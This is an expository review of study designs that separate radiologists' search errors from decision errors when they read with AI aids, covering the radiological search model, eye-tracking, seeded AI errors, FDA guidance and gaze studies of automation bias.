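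A study without healthy cases has no false-alarm rate per case, so d′ and c cannot be calculated. In *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, Ba, Shams and colleagues (2020) inserted one to five artificial lesions into each of 15 normal scans and told their 20 readers that every scan contained at least one. Readers who scrolled back and forth through the liver more often found more of the faintest lesions. Marks alone could not show whether these readers searched better or marked more freely. Gaze tracking showed that they also fixated on more of the lesions, which suggests that at least part of the difference was in search.

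Scoring by location also requires a rule for how close a mark must be to the lesion to count as correct. Ba and colleagues accepted marks within twice the lesion's radius of its centre. Allowing a larger distance penalises fewer readers who saw the lesion but clicked carelessly, but it also credits more marks on harmless tissue beside the lesion. In *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms tried to avoid a fixed distance by estimating the probability that each mark came from seeing the lesion. They call their results preliminary because the dataset was small.

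### Adding a search stage

Chakraborty's radiological search model tries to infer whether readers overlooked or dismissed the lesions they left unmarked. In the first stage, the reader picks out regions to consider. In the second, the reader examines each of these regions and marks it if the evidence is strong enough. The model has four main quantities:

- ν (nu) is the probability that the reader considers a given lesion.
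- λ (lambda) is the average number of harmless regions that the reader considers per image.
- μ (mu) is the separation between the evidence from lesions and the evidence from harmless regions, among those considered.
- ζ (zeta) is the amount of evidence that the reader requires before marking a region.

Detection corresponds to ν, and the decision to μ and ζ. The reader marks a lesion with probability ν · Φ(μ − ζ) and makes an average of λ · Φ(−ζ) false marks per image.

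Consider a reader with ν = 0.9, μ = 2 and ζ = 1 who considers one harmless region per image. This reader marks 0.9 × Φ(1), or 76%, of lesions. There are several ways for that figure to fall to 59%:

| What changes | ν | μ | ζ | λ | Lesions marked | False marks per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 76% | 0.16 |
| Considers fewer lesions | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 59% | 0.16 |
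| Requires more evidence | 0.9 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 59% | 0.05 |
| Requires more evidence and considers more harmless regions | 0.9 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 59% | 0.16 |
| Judges lesions less accurately | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 59% | 0.16 |

If researchers know that λ and μ have not changed, they can use the false marks to distinguish a search problem from a stricter threshold. Otherwise, the same 59% and 0.16 can come from a reader who overlooks lesions, one who applies a stricter threshold but considers more harmless regions, or one who has become worse at judging what is in view.

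Confidence scores can help with the last of these. Readers who consider fewer lesions should be as confident as before about the ones they still consider, whereas readers who judge lesions less accurately should be less confident. In the example, 59% of the marked lesions would have evidence above 2 if ν had fallen, compared with 42% if μ had fallen. But readers choose their own cut-off for each step of the confidence scale, and researchers have to estimate those cut-offs too.

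In *Chapter 36 RSM fitting*, Chakraborty reports that his early attempts to estimate the model from radiologists' FROC curves failed because changes in one parameter can offset changes in another. A higher λ produces more candidates for false marks, and a higher ζ removes them, so the number of marks stays the same. For lesions, ν and ζ offset each other in the same way. The attempts worked for software because its developers can see every region the program found, including those too weak to show to a radiologist. ν is the share of lesions that appear on this full list, and λ is the number of harmless regions on it per image.

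His later method instead fits ordinary ROC curves, which contain no locations. This can work because the model predicts a distinctive curve, whose end point depends on how well the reader searches. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 31 Radiological search model predictions*, explains that some healthy images contain nothing the reader would consider. With λ = 1, this is true of 37% of them, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 63% however lenient the reader becomes, and the curve stops there. On diseased images with one lesion each, sensitivity cannot exceed 1 − e^(−λ)(1 − ν), which is 96% if ν is 0.9 and 89% if it is 0.7.

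Readers rarely get near that end. At ζ = 1, the reader in the example flags only 15% of healthy images, and everything from 15% to 63% is extrapolation. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that evidence from the regions follows bell curves of equal width and that finding one lesion does not affect the chance of finding another. The second assumption conflicts with the research on lesions missed after a first finding.

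Chakraborty gives a worked fit for one radiologist in a study of mammogram processing. The estimates were ν = 0.80, μ = 3.66, ζ = 1.50 and λ = 9.87. They imply that the radiologist considered almost ten harmless regions per image and marked an average of 0.66 per image. They also imply that the radiologist never considered 20% of the lesions and considered but dismissed only about 1%. Failures of detection would account for 94% of the misses. In the eye-tracking studies compared earlier, search and recognition errors together made up between 15% and 61% of misses. The images and readers were different, so the fit could be right, but 94% is a surprising result to accept from a curve without location or gaze data. Chakraborty acknowledges that most datasets are too small for the usual test of whether the model fits, and the test was not possible for this one.

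From fits to 14 datasets with 80 readers, Chakraborty concludes that search is what limits radiologists' performance. In *Chapter 9 Lesion localization and classification performances*, he defines search performance as the chance of finding a lesion multiplied by the chance of considering no harmless regions. With one lesion per diseased image, this is ν · e^(−λ). Because the measure also penalizes considering harmless regions, his conclusion does not mean that radiologists overlook most of the cancers they miss. *Validation and statistical power comparison of methods for analyzing free response observer performance studies* simulates a typical human reader with ν = 0.8 and λ = 1.3. That reader considers four out of five lesions but has a search performance of only 0.22. The score is low mainly because the reader also considers harmless regions, so marking the missed lesions would do little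 to raise it.

The search and decision quantities are also related, because faint lesions are harder both to find and to judge. In a simple version that Chakraborty proposes, λ is inversely proportional to μ, and ν rises with μ. Halving μ from 2 to 1 would double λ and reduce ν from 0.90 to 0.68. A change in image quality would therefore look like a change in both stages, even if the reader searched the same way as before.

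Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by measuring the first stage with an eye tracker. In *Application of Threshold-bias Independent Analysis to Eye-tracking and FROC Data*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms recorded marks and gaze while eight breast radiologists read 120 mammograms. They counted a region as considered if a reader looked at it for more than 800 ms. On healthy images, readers considered an average of 3.7 regions and marked 0.9. On diseased images, they considered 74% of the lesions and marked 72%.

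Readers may have considered and dismissed more lesions than these averages suggest. The averages suggest that readers marked almost every lesion they considered, but the gaze figure is too low for at least two readers. One marked 78% of the lesions but had considered only 63% according to the gaze data, and another marked 68% but had considered 59%. Under the model, readers can only mark lesions they have considered, so both must have recognised some lesions in less than 800 ms.

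Chakraborty also describes a way to measure μ directly. Researchers would first use gaze to find the regions a radiologist considers, then show the same radiologist pairs of these regions, one with a lesion and one without, and ask which one contains the lesion. With μ = 2, the radiologist should choose correctly 92% of the time. Radiologists remember lesions they have already found, so each lesion can appear only once. This makes the study hard to carry out, as Chakraborty says from experience.

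### Asking readers what they noticed

Researchers can ask readers to mark everything they considered, including findings they judged benign. This produces the kind of full candidate list that makes software easy to analyse. Suppose a reader reports 60 of 100 cancers, marks 25 as benign and leaves 15 unmarked. The benign marks show that 25 of the 40 misses were failures of decision and at most 15 were failures of detection. The reader may have considered some of those 15 without marking them.

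A complete log would be a lot of work. In the study of marks and gaze, readers would have made about four times as many marks on healthy images if they had recorded every region that held their attention. They would probably still have left things out, because, as Chakraborty notes in *Chapter 29 Visual Search*, readers are not aware of all the decisions they make while scanning an image. A log contains only the findings that a reader noticed, remembered and thought worth writing down.

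Keeping a log may also change the reading. A radiologist who has to write "benign" beside a spot may look at it again and decide to report it. Others may mark spots as benign to protect themselves in case they are wrong. Researchers can check for both effects by having the same readers interpret some cases without a log and comparing their recall rates.

According to Chakraborty, the researchers in one early study gave readers 15 seconds to search each chest X-ray for a nodule and told them to remember any locations they suspected and then rejected. The readers rated the image afterwards. This avoided interrupting the search, but it relied on memory. The eye tracker also stopped after 15 seconds, so the researchers had no gaze data for anything new that readers noticed while giving their answers.

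Some studies already collect a crude version of the log. In the Swedish study, a rating of 1 meant that the reader saw no lesion, so a reader who gave a 2 to a mammogram with one of the 61 cancers that nobody flagged had at least seen something. But the rating applied to the whole mammogram, so what they saw could have been a harmless spot in the other breast.

Confidence in a negative answer is another clue, because a reader who dismissed a worrying mass might be less sure that the image is normal than a reader who saw nothing. Researchers would first need to know whether a reader's confidence reflects accuracy. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau describe a measure of this, meta-d′, which does not depend on whether the reader tends towards one answer. Even a high meta-d′ would not make the clue reliable for individual cancers, because an expert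 may wrongly dismiss a mass with complete confidence.

Probe questions are more specific. After the reader gives a final answer, the researcher points to a location and asks whether the reader had noticed anything there. The reader doesn't have to log every harmless spot, and the question can't alter an answer already given. But the question draws attention to the cancer, and a reader who sees it only then may sincerely believe that they noticed it earlier, or may be too embarrassed to admit that they missed it.

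Researchers can estimate the size of this problem by also asking about healthy locations. For instance, a reader might claim to have noticed 12 of 20 missed cancers and eight of 20 healthy spots. If the reader says yes to 40% of the places they never noticed, they actually noticed about seven of the cancers, because seven plus 40% of the other 13 is about 12. This correction is too large if the reader did notice some of the healthy spots. It works best with healthy spots that readers have no reason to look at, but those spots are also easier to reject than a cancer.

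The timing of the questions also involves a trade-off. Readers who are asked questions after every image will soon expect them and may search more thoroughly. Questions at the end of a session don't affect the search, but by then readers may have forgotten what they saw on the first few images.

When radiologists think aloud, researchers can learn why they failed to report an abnormality. A radiologist who calls it a blood vessel has noticed it and made the wrong decision. If the radiologist doesn't mention it, the error is harder to classify. Readers look at far more places than they can describe, so they may dismiss many spots without mentioning them. If so, the think-aloud study by Berbaum and colleagues would have counted some decision errors as failures to notice.

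Those readers missed fewer lesions when they talked, which also complicates any test of AI. If talking makes readers search more carefully, they may find on their own some of the lesions that the software would have pointed out. Having them think aloud in both the aided and unaided sessions would keep the comparison fair, but the study would then understate how much the software helps radiologists search when they read in silence.

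## Study designs that test one stage at a time

Researchers can also study detection and decision separately by controlling what the AI shows and when. For example, if marks appear only after a reader has finished searching, they cannot have changed that search. A study that compares reading with and without a finished AI product measures only the product's combined effect on both stages.

### When the AI output appears

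A crossover study, with a washout period of several weeks between sessions, measures the total effect of having AI from the start, including changes in where readers look, when they stop and how they judge what they find. It is much less informative about individual cases. Suppose a reader recalls 80 of 100 cancers without AI and 84 with it, picking up 12 that were missed without AI and missing eight that were recalled without it. If two unaided sessions would also have produced eight changes in each direction, the AI accounts for a net gain of about four cancers, but there is no way to identify which four of the 12 were recalled because of the AI.

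Researchers can avoid this problem with a second-reader study, also called a sequential study, that locks the unaided answer so the reader can add to it but not erase it. The reader gives the AI-aided answer minutes later, so almost every change is a response to the AI or to the extra look at the image. Having readers look again at some cases without AI output would show how much the extra look contributes.

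Locking readers' answers before they see the AI's marks can also separate detection from decision, if readers log the spots they judged benign. When a reader reports a cancer only after the AI marks it, an earlier log entry for that spot shows that the AI changed the reader's judgement. If there is no entry, the AI probably drew attention to something the reader had not noticed.

Sequential reading, in which readers answer unaided before they see the AI's marks, misses any effect of AI on the initial search. Software that causes harm only by leading readers to skip unmarked regions would look harmless in this design. Concurrent reading shows the marks from the start, so that harm can occur, but it provides no unaided answer from the same reading. When the reader and the AI both miss a cancer, researchers need separate unaided readings of the same image to estimate how often readers would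 have found it alone.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two arrangements using 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the radiologists judged whether each of 33 listed findings was present. Eleven saw the AI output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before revealing the AI output, and could then revise them. The output was a confidence figure for each finding, with a red triangle beside the finding's name if the figure was 60% or higher. It did not show where on the X-ray the finding was.

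The eight radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even when their first answer disagreed with the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time. Of the 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and 18 removed a finding that it had not flagged.

Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first and then saw it. The second group's 47 additions amount to about four percentage points, so that group must have reported roughly 61% before seeing the AI. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the AI from the start added about ten points and seeing it afterwards added about four. The timing made little difference for findings that needed immediate care (67% versus 65%) but more for the others (76% versus 65%).

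The 60% threshold also let the researchers separate the effect of the triangle from that of the confidence figure. A finding with 59% confidence should look much like one with 61%, but only the second has a triangle. At the threshold, the share of findings that radiologists reported jumped by 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's output from the start and by 11 points when they answered first. The second group had given nearly all of its answers before any triangle appeared, so much of its jump probably came from the X-rays or from the straight-line model the researchers fitted. The 13-point difference is a better estimate of how much more the triangle influenced radiologists who saw it immediately.

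Overall accuracy was 91% when readers had the AI from the start and 90% when they had it afterwards, compared with 94% for the AI alone. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, readers who saw the AI first did slightly better when it was right (96% compared with 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). The study was too small to establish differences of this size.

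Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished answer takes effort, which would explain why so few answers changed. Readers may also dislike contradicting themselves, or the AI may have added little to what they had already seen. If either of the first two explanations is right, a sequential study would underestimate how strongly readers follow a product that shows its output immediately.

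The study's results do not show at which stage the errors occurred. Every answer on the form defaulted to "no", so a missed finding could be one that the radiologist never looked for, looked for but did not see, or saw and dismissed. The list of 33 findings also prompted the radiologists, who in clinical practice have to think of the possible findings themselves.

### Seeded errors

Researchers can measure how wrong AI output affects readers by seeding errors, which means deliberately making some of the output wrong. Ideally, half of the readers see the correct output for an image and half see the wrong output, so that the image is the same in both groups. If researchers instead compared images the AI happened to get right with images it happened to get wrong, they could mistake the effect of difficult images for the effect of wrong output, because software often fails on difficult images,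 where readers would also do badly without it.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists had to say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, they also saw labels of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from different AI programs. The researchers had actually assigned the labels themselves, deliberately mislabelling four X-rays with cancer and eight without.

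The labels were the same in all three AI sessions, but the researchers varied two other things. They told the radiologists that the AI result would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted, and in one session they drew a box around the suspicious region of each "abnormal" X-ray. One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis included five. For the 12 mislabelled X-rays, the estimated error rates were:

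| | No AI | Kept on file, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept on file, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when labelled "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for CT when labelled "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The wrong labels clearly made the radiologists worse. The paper's summary reports that all six increases over reading without AI were statistically significant, but the main text gives a p-value of 0.052 for false alarms with the box, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

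The evidence that the box or the deletion protected radiologists from wrong labels is much weaker. Five radiologists each read four mislabelled cancers per session, which makes 20 readings, so the fall in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% is a difference of two or three readings. When the radiologists thought that the result would be deleted, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, or by about two in 40 readings.

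The box also could not have directly helped radiologists find the four mislabelled cancers. It appeared only on X-rays labelled "abnormal", so these cancers looked the same in the sessions with and without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could explain the improvement equally well.

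Keeping the result on file was supposed to make radiologists worry about a record of their disagreeing with the AI. But they knew this was research and nobody could sue them, so keeping the result might have a larger effect in practice. The study had no session in which the result was deleted and a box was shown, so it cannot show whether the box matters more when radiologists worry about the record.

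The study also does not show how the wrong labels caused the errors, because the radiologists gave only a yes-or-no answer about follow-up. A radiologist who missed a cancer labelled "normal" may have stopped searching early, or may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because of the label. Researchers can use seeded errors to show that the AI output caused extra mistakes, but they need location marks, gaze data or a different set of conditions to tell whether those mistakes occurred in detection or decision.

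### Varying marks and scores separately

A two-by-two design, also called a factorial design, tests location marks and malignancy scores separately. It has four conditions:

| | No score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **No mark** | Neither | Score only |
| **Mark** | Mark only | Both |

In the condition with only a score, it is better for readers to click on a finding and receive a score for that spot than to receive a score for the whole image. A score for the whole image might make readers search for longer, as the message that Patterson and Kunar displayed beside mammograms might. When readers have to click, the software offers no help with findings they have not detected, and the clicks also record what they considered. Researchers would have to limit the number of clicks, or readers could find cancers by clicking all over the image and watching for high scores.

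Each question about the software has its own comparison:

- Do marks help readers find cancers? Compare mark only with neither.
- Do scores help readers judge the findings they detect themselves? Compare score only with neither.
- Do scores help once the software has pointed out the location? Compare both with mark only.
- Does a score help more when there is also a mark? Subtract the gain from the score without marks from its gain with marks. The result is called the interaction.

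The invented readers A and B, who each missed 20 of 100 cancers, show what this design can reveal. A never looked at 15 of hers, and B saw and dismissed 15 of his. Suppose that correct marks bring every cancer to their attention, and that a correct score persuades them to report 60% of the cancers they would otherwise have seen and dismissed:

| Sensitivity | Neither | Mark only | Score only | Both |
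|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80% | 94% | 83% | 98% |
| Reader B | 80% | 84% | 89% | 94% |

Researchers who tested only the complete product would find gains of 18 points for A and 14 for B, and might conclude that it helps both readers in much the same way. The two middle columns show that A benefits mostly from the marks and B mostly from the scores. Researchers would also have to compare false alarms across the four conditions, because readers who simply become more willing to recall patients would find more cancers in every column.

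Readers can still infer from a mark that the software rated the spot as suspicious, so comparing mark only with neither does not completely isolate search. Researchers can weaken this inference by placing as many marks on harmless spots as on cancers and telling readers so. A mark then shows readers where to look but gives them very little information about what is there.

Combining this design with seeded errors tests the decision stage more directly. In a real product, the mark and the score usually come from the same calculation, so a marked cancer also has a high score. Researchers who choose the output can mark a cancer and give it a low score. If readers dismiss it more often than when it has the same mark but no score, the low score has changed their judgement of a finding whose location they had been given. A harmless spot with a high score tests for the opposite mistake, which is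 judging the spot to be cancer.

If every reader interprets every case in all four conditions, each reader sees the same images four times and may remember them. Researchers can instead divide the cases and readers into four groups and rotate the conditions, so that every group of cases appears in every condition but each reader sees each case only once. This arrangement, called a Latin square, avoids the memory problem, but researchers can no longer compare two answers by the same reader on the same image. With equal numbers of independent readings in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of marks or scores, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many readings.

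### Session order, memory and sample size

A fixed order of sessions can create an apparent effect of AI. Suppose AI raises sensitivity by five points and practice adds three more between the first and second sessions. A study that always runs the unaided session first will measure a gain of eight points. In a crossover study, the gain would be eight points for the cases read unaided first and two points for those read with AI first, which average to the correct five.

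Order can still affect the results of a crossover study. A reader who sees the AI mark several faint calcifications in the first session may look for them in the second, unaided session and find more. The study would then underestimate the benefit of the AI. Using separate groups of readers, as Fogliato and colleagues did, prevents this, but any difference in skill between the groups then affects the result. Their study balanced the groups by experience and by earlier work labelling images for AI, which helps, but with only 11 radiologists in one group and eight in the other, a difference in skill could remain.

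Longer gaps between sessions reduce the chance that readers remember an image, and the FDA notes that a gap of more than four weeks may be advisable. Bernstein and colleagues left an average of 114 days between sessions, but a radiologist who sees an unusual X-ray four times may still recognise it.

The number of readers limits how precisely a study can estimate the average benefit of an AI product, however many images each of them reads. If the benefit varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of six percentage points, this variation alone gives a study with five readers a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points in either direction. With 20 readers, the margin is about 2.8 points.

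Images vary too. If one of the four cancers that Bernstein and colleagues mislabelled was unusually easy to dismiss, adding more radiologists would not have corrected for it. The 450 answers from five radiologists reading 90 X-rays are not independent. A multi-reader, multi-case analysis treats the readers and the cases as two samples and includes the uncertainty from both. The FDA asks for confidence intervals that reflect both sources of uncertainty and, where it matters, uncertainty in the reference standard.

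*Who Goes First?* calculates its standard errors by resampling the radiologists but not the X-rays, so these errors reflect how much the results might change with other radiologists, but not with 40 other X-rays. Before the analysis, the researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, so they could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

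### Too many cancers and too many AI errors

Enriching a study with cancers changes how readers work. Wolfe argues that the rarity of a target affects both search and judgement. People who seldom find what they are looking for stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report something, so they miss more. In an enriched study, readers would therefore tend to search longer and report findings on weaker evidence than they would in the clinic. The FDA calls the resulting distortion context bias.

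Comparing aided and unaided readings of the same enriched set may still misjudge how much AI helps in the clinic. If readers stop searching earlier in the clinic than in the study, they will make more search errors that AI marks could correct, and the study will understate the benefit of the marks. AI scores could also help more in the clinic if readers there dismiss more of the cancers they see. Researchers could check by giving two groups of readers the same test cases, mixed with different numbers of healthy cases, and comparing the benefit of AI in each group.

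Enrichment also changes how far readers ought to trust the AI. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, the sham AI correctly labelled 41 of the 45 X-rays with cancer and 37 of the 45 without. If the same software read images from a population in which four people in 1,000 had cancer, its labels would mean something very different:

| | In the study | With 4 cancers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
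| "Abnormal" labels that are correct | 84% | 2% |
| "Normal" labels that hide a cancer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,300 |

Radiologists using this software in such a population would learn to doubt "abnormal" labels and rely on "normal" ones. They might then accept fewer false alarms than the radiologists in the study did, and miss more of the cancers that the AI missed. The study's rates for these two mistakes therefore cannot be assumed to apply to that population. Showing AI errors at a realistic rate would solve the problem in principle, but each reader would have to interpret thousands of images to see even one cancer that the AI missed.

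Readers in a laboratory also know that their answers do not affect any patient. They may be less careful than usual, or more careful because they think someone is judging them. Bernstein and colleagues encouraged effort by falsely telling the radiologists that the researchers would compare their performance. The radiologists also tended to do the readings on research or administrative days, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

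A trial in routine care avoids most of these problems, but the FDA notes that such a trial may need an impractical number of patients when the disease is rare.

### What US regulators ask for

US regulators have separate rules for detection aids and diagnosis aids. The FDA still lists its 2022 guidance on studies of detection aids as final. The guidance is nonbinding, so manufacturers can use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

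The FDA suggests a sequential design for a detection aid that works as a second reader, and a crossover design for one that readers use concurrently. The comparison should normally be with unaided reading, although manufacturers of a second-reader product can also compare it with double reading by two clinicians. Manufacturers should choose their outcome measures and analysis before the study starts, preferably with a measure based on the ROC curve as the main result and sensitivity and specificity alongside it. They also have to justify their numbers of readers and cases, but the FDA's guidance does not set a minimum for either.

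The guidance notes that readers may respond to the timing of the output and to the number, size and shape of the marks, but it contains no recommendation to vary these one at a time. It also advises against enriching a study with cases chosen by how the AI performed on them. This is sensible for estimating a product's average benefit, because a manufacturer could otherwise select images on which its software performs well. But it also means that a study done for regulators is unlikely to contain enough AI errors to show how readers respond to them, which is the purpose of seeding errors.

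The binding rule for detection aids, reproduced by FindLaw, requires evidence that the product improves reader performance. Manufacturers may use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or reader studies, "as applicable".

The 2022 guidance does not cover diagnosis aids, which have their own rule in the eCFR. That rule requires manufacturers to show that the software improves reader performance and to test it on its own. The label must describe how clinicians are meant to read with the software, but the rule does not prescribe a study design. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide for regulatory specialists, describes the study requirements as comparable to those for detection aids, with both standalone testing and a reader study.

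The two kinds of study are still not interchangeable. In December 2025 the FDA announced that it had received a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions. It refused the petition in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said the methods for evaluating a detection aid differ from those for software that scores a finding the user has already picked out. This matches the distinction between marks and scores in the two-by-two design. Carey also reports that over several years the FDA had put every application under one product code on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing.

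Some products both detect and diagnose. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* puts them in a separate class, and the 2022 guidance applies only to their detection function. Manufacturers must show improved "detection and/or diagnostic performance" in aided reading, according to ODT's *FDA defines radiological computer assisted detection and diagnosis software* (2018), a trade-press account of the rule. That wording apparently allows a manufacturer to submit a single result for the whole product without showing whether readers found more cancers or judged them more accurately.

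## How AI prompts change where readers look

An AI prompt is a mark or score that the software places on part of an image. It can lead a reader to a cancer, but it can also discourage the reader from searching elsewhere. In 2012 Drew and colleagues tested older computer-aided detection in a laboratory. People without medical training searched noisy images for a target, and the software marked most of the targets but not all. The marks improved performance overall, but people who had them looked at less of each image and missed more of the unmarked targets than people who searched without marks.

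Since 2025, three teams have tracked the eye movements of clinicians reading with AI prompts. In one study, readers looked at less of the breast on mammograms, while in another they looked at more of the lungs on chest X-rays. In the third, readers missed many more cancers when the AI failed to mark them, which a commentator has attributed to a narrower search.

### More time on the lesion, less of the breast

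In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) asked 12 breast screening radiologists to read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read with and without Transpara, a commercial system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| Average | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
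| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until the first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

Only the changes in the area under the curve, breast coverage and lesion time were statistically significant. In 900 readings of women with cancer, the radiologists made 50 more recalls with AI, and in 900 readings of healthy women they made 19 fewer. A change in criterion alone would have raised or lowered both numbers, so the software probably helped them tell the two groups apart.

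Gommers and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the breast that lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of any fixation. With AI, coverage fell by about a seventh, while time on the lesion rose by almost a quarter. Reading time barely changed, so the radiologists spent about as long on a smaller area.

The marks did not lead readers to look at the cancer any sooner. *Sharper Screening*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, suggests that this is because the radiologists tended to look over more of the breast before they switched on the marks, and then concentrated on the marked regions. Without AI, their gaze reached the lesion in 3.4 seconds on average, so in the aided readings they had probably looked at most lesions before any mark appeared.

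The summary suggests that this order of working may reduce automation bias, because readers search for themselves first. The coverage figures cast some doubt on this. Total coverage was lower than without AI, which would not have happened if the radiologists had completed their usual search before switching on the marks. They apparently left out part of that search, perhaps because they knew the marks were available.

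Readers may also search less when the AI finds nothing suspicious. *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives one radiologist's coverage of two women's mammograms. With AI, coverage fell from 8.5% to 6.3% for a woman with cancer whom the AI rated very high risk, and from 12.3% to 9.2% for a healthy woman whom it rated low risk. The healthy woman's mammogram had no high-scoring mark to hold the radiologist's attention. Two examples are weak evidence, but most screening examinations are of healthy women. If a low-risk rating shortens the search, it will do so in many readings, including those of the few women whose cancers the AI missed.

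A narrower search does no harm if the software is right about where to look. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Jeremy Wolfe points out that the AI alone outperformed the readers using it and that they could have trusted it more. That may be true on average for these 150 women, but the average does not show how readers did on the cancers that the AI rated as harmless, which they would be more likely to miss with a narrower search.

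Gommers and colleagues also sorted the misses into search, recognition and decision errors. According to *Sharper Screening*, none of the three differed significantly between aided and unaided reading. This is weak evidence that the AI left the mix of errors unchanged. The radiologists missed 165 cancers without AI and 115 with it, and even that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Splitting the misses into three smaller groups makes a real change in any one harder to detect. The longer looks at marked lesions could also have turned some recognition errors into decision errors.

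### Chest X-rays with boxes from the start

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in coverage. Their three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. In one session, boxes were visible from the moment each image opened. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but they had chosen which images got boxes themselves:

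- 96 X-rays had a correct box around the nodule.
- 12 had a nodule but no box.
- 12 had a nodule and a box in the wrong place.
- 48 healthy X-rays had no box.
- 12 healthy X-rays had a false box.

The main gaze analysis covered only the 96 X-rays with a correct box. When the boxes were visible, the radiologists on average read these X-rays for 4.9 seconds longer, looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly".

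With only three readers, the individual results are more informative than the averages. Each cell below shows the result without boxes, then with them. The gaze figures are medians, and the counts are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 10.2 → 14.6 s | 4.4 → 5.2 s | 8.6 → 13.2 s |
| Time to first look at the nodule | 1.9 → 1.0 s | 2.7 → 1.8 s | 1.4 → 0.7 s |
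| Time on the nodule | 1.2 → 2.2 s | 0.4 → 1.1 s | 1.3 → 3.3 s |
| Lung covered | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |
| Nodules reported, of 96 with a correct box | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodules reported, of 24 without a correct box | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| False alarms, of 12 healthy X-rays with a false box | 0 → 1 | 5 → 10 | 0 → 2 |
| False alarms, of 48 healthy X-rays with no box | 3 → 13 | 17 → 1 | 2 → 6 |

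Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost completely, reporting 95 of the 96 correctly boxed nodules but only two of the other 24. Without boxes, this reader had reported 16 of those 24. The other two radiologists reported slightly more of the 24 with boxes than without. Averaging the results of all three would hide one reader's severe automation bias.

The boxes may have corrected some of Radiologist 2's search errors. This reader spent almost no time looking at a quarter or more of the nodules without boxes, but looked at three-quarters of them for half a second or more with boxes. The reader also looked at more of the lungs on correctly boxed X-rays, but that doesn't show that a reader will search carefully when the box is missing. To find out why Radiologist 2 missed 22 nodules, researchers would need to know whether this reader looked at them.

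### Why coverage fell in one study and rose in the other

The order of the sessions may explain much of the difference. Matsumoto and colleagues always showed the boxes in the first session and ran the unaided session at least two weeks later. By then the radiologists had read all 180 X-rays once, so practice alone could have made them read faster and look around less.

The false alarms on the 48 healthy X-rays that never had a box fit this explanation. Radiologist 1 made 13 in the first session and three in the second, and Radiologist 3 made six and then two. Since no box prompted these false alarms, the two readers seem to have been more thorough in general, or more willing to report, in the first session. Or they may have searched unmarked images harder because they knew that the supposed AI missed a fifth of all nodules. Reversing the session order for half of the readers would have helped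 to distinguish practice from distrust of the AI.

The timing of the prompts also differed, and prompts may widen the search when they appear early but narrow it when they appear late. A reader who sees a box immediately can deal with it in the first few seconds and spend the remaining time on the rest of the lung. The radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study chose when to switch on the marks, and then concentrated on the marked regions.

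An experiment with students counts against timing as the main explanation. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, had 16 undergraduates search simulated breast images with and without boxes from a neural network. The boxes were visible from the start, as they were on the chest X-rays, but half of the students did the sessions with boxes first and half did them last. With boxes, coverage of single images fell from 58% to 44% in searches for a microcalcification and from 45% to 41% in searches for a mass. Boxes can therefore narrow a search even when they are visible from the start. The students knew which lesion to look for and that there was at most one, so they had less reason than a radiologist to keep searching after checking the boxes.

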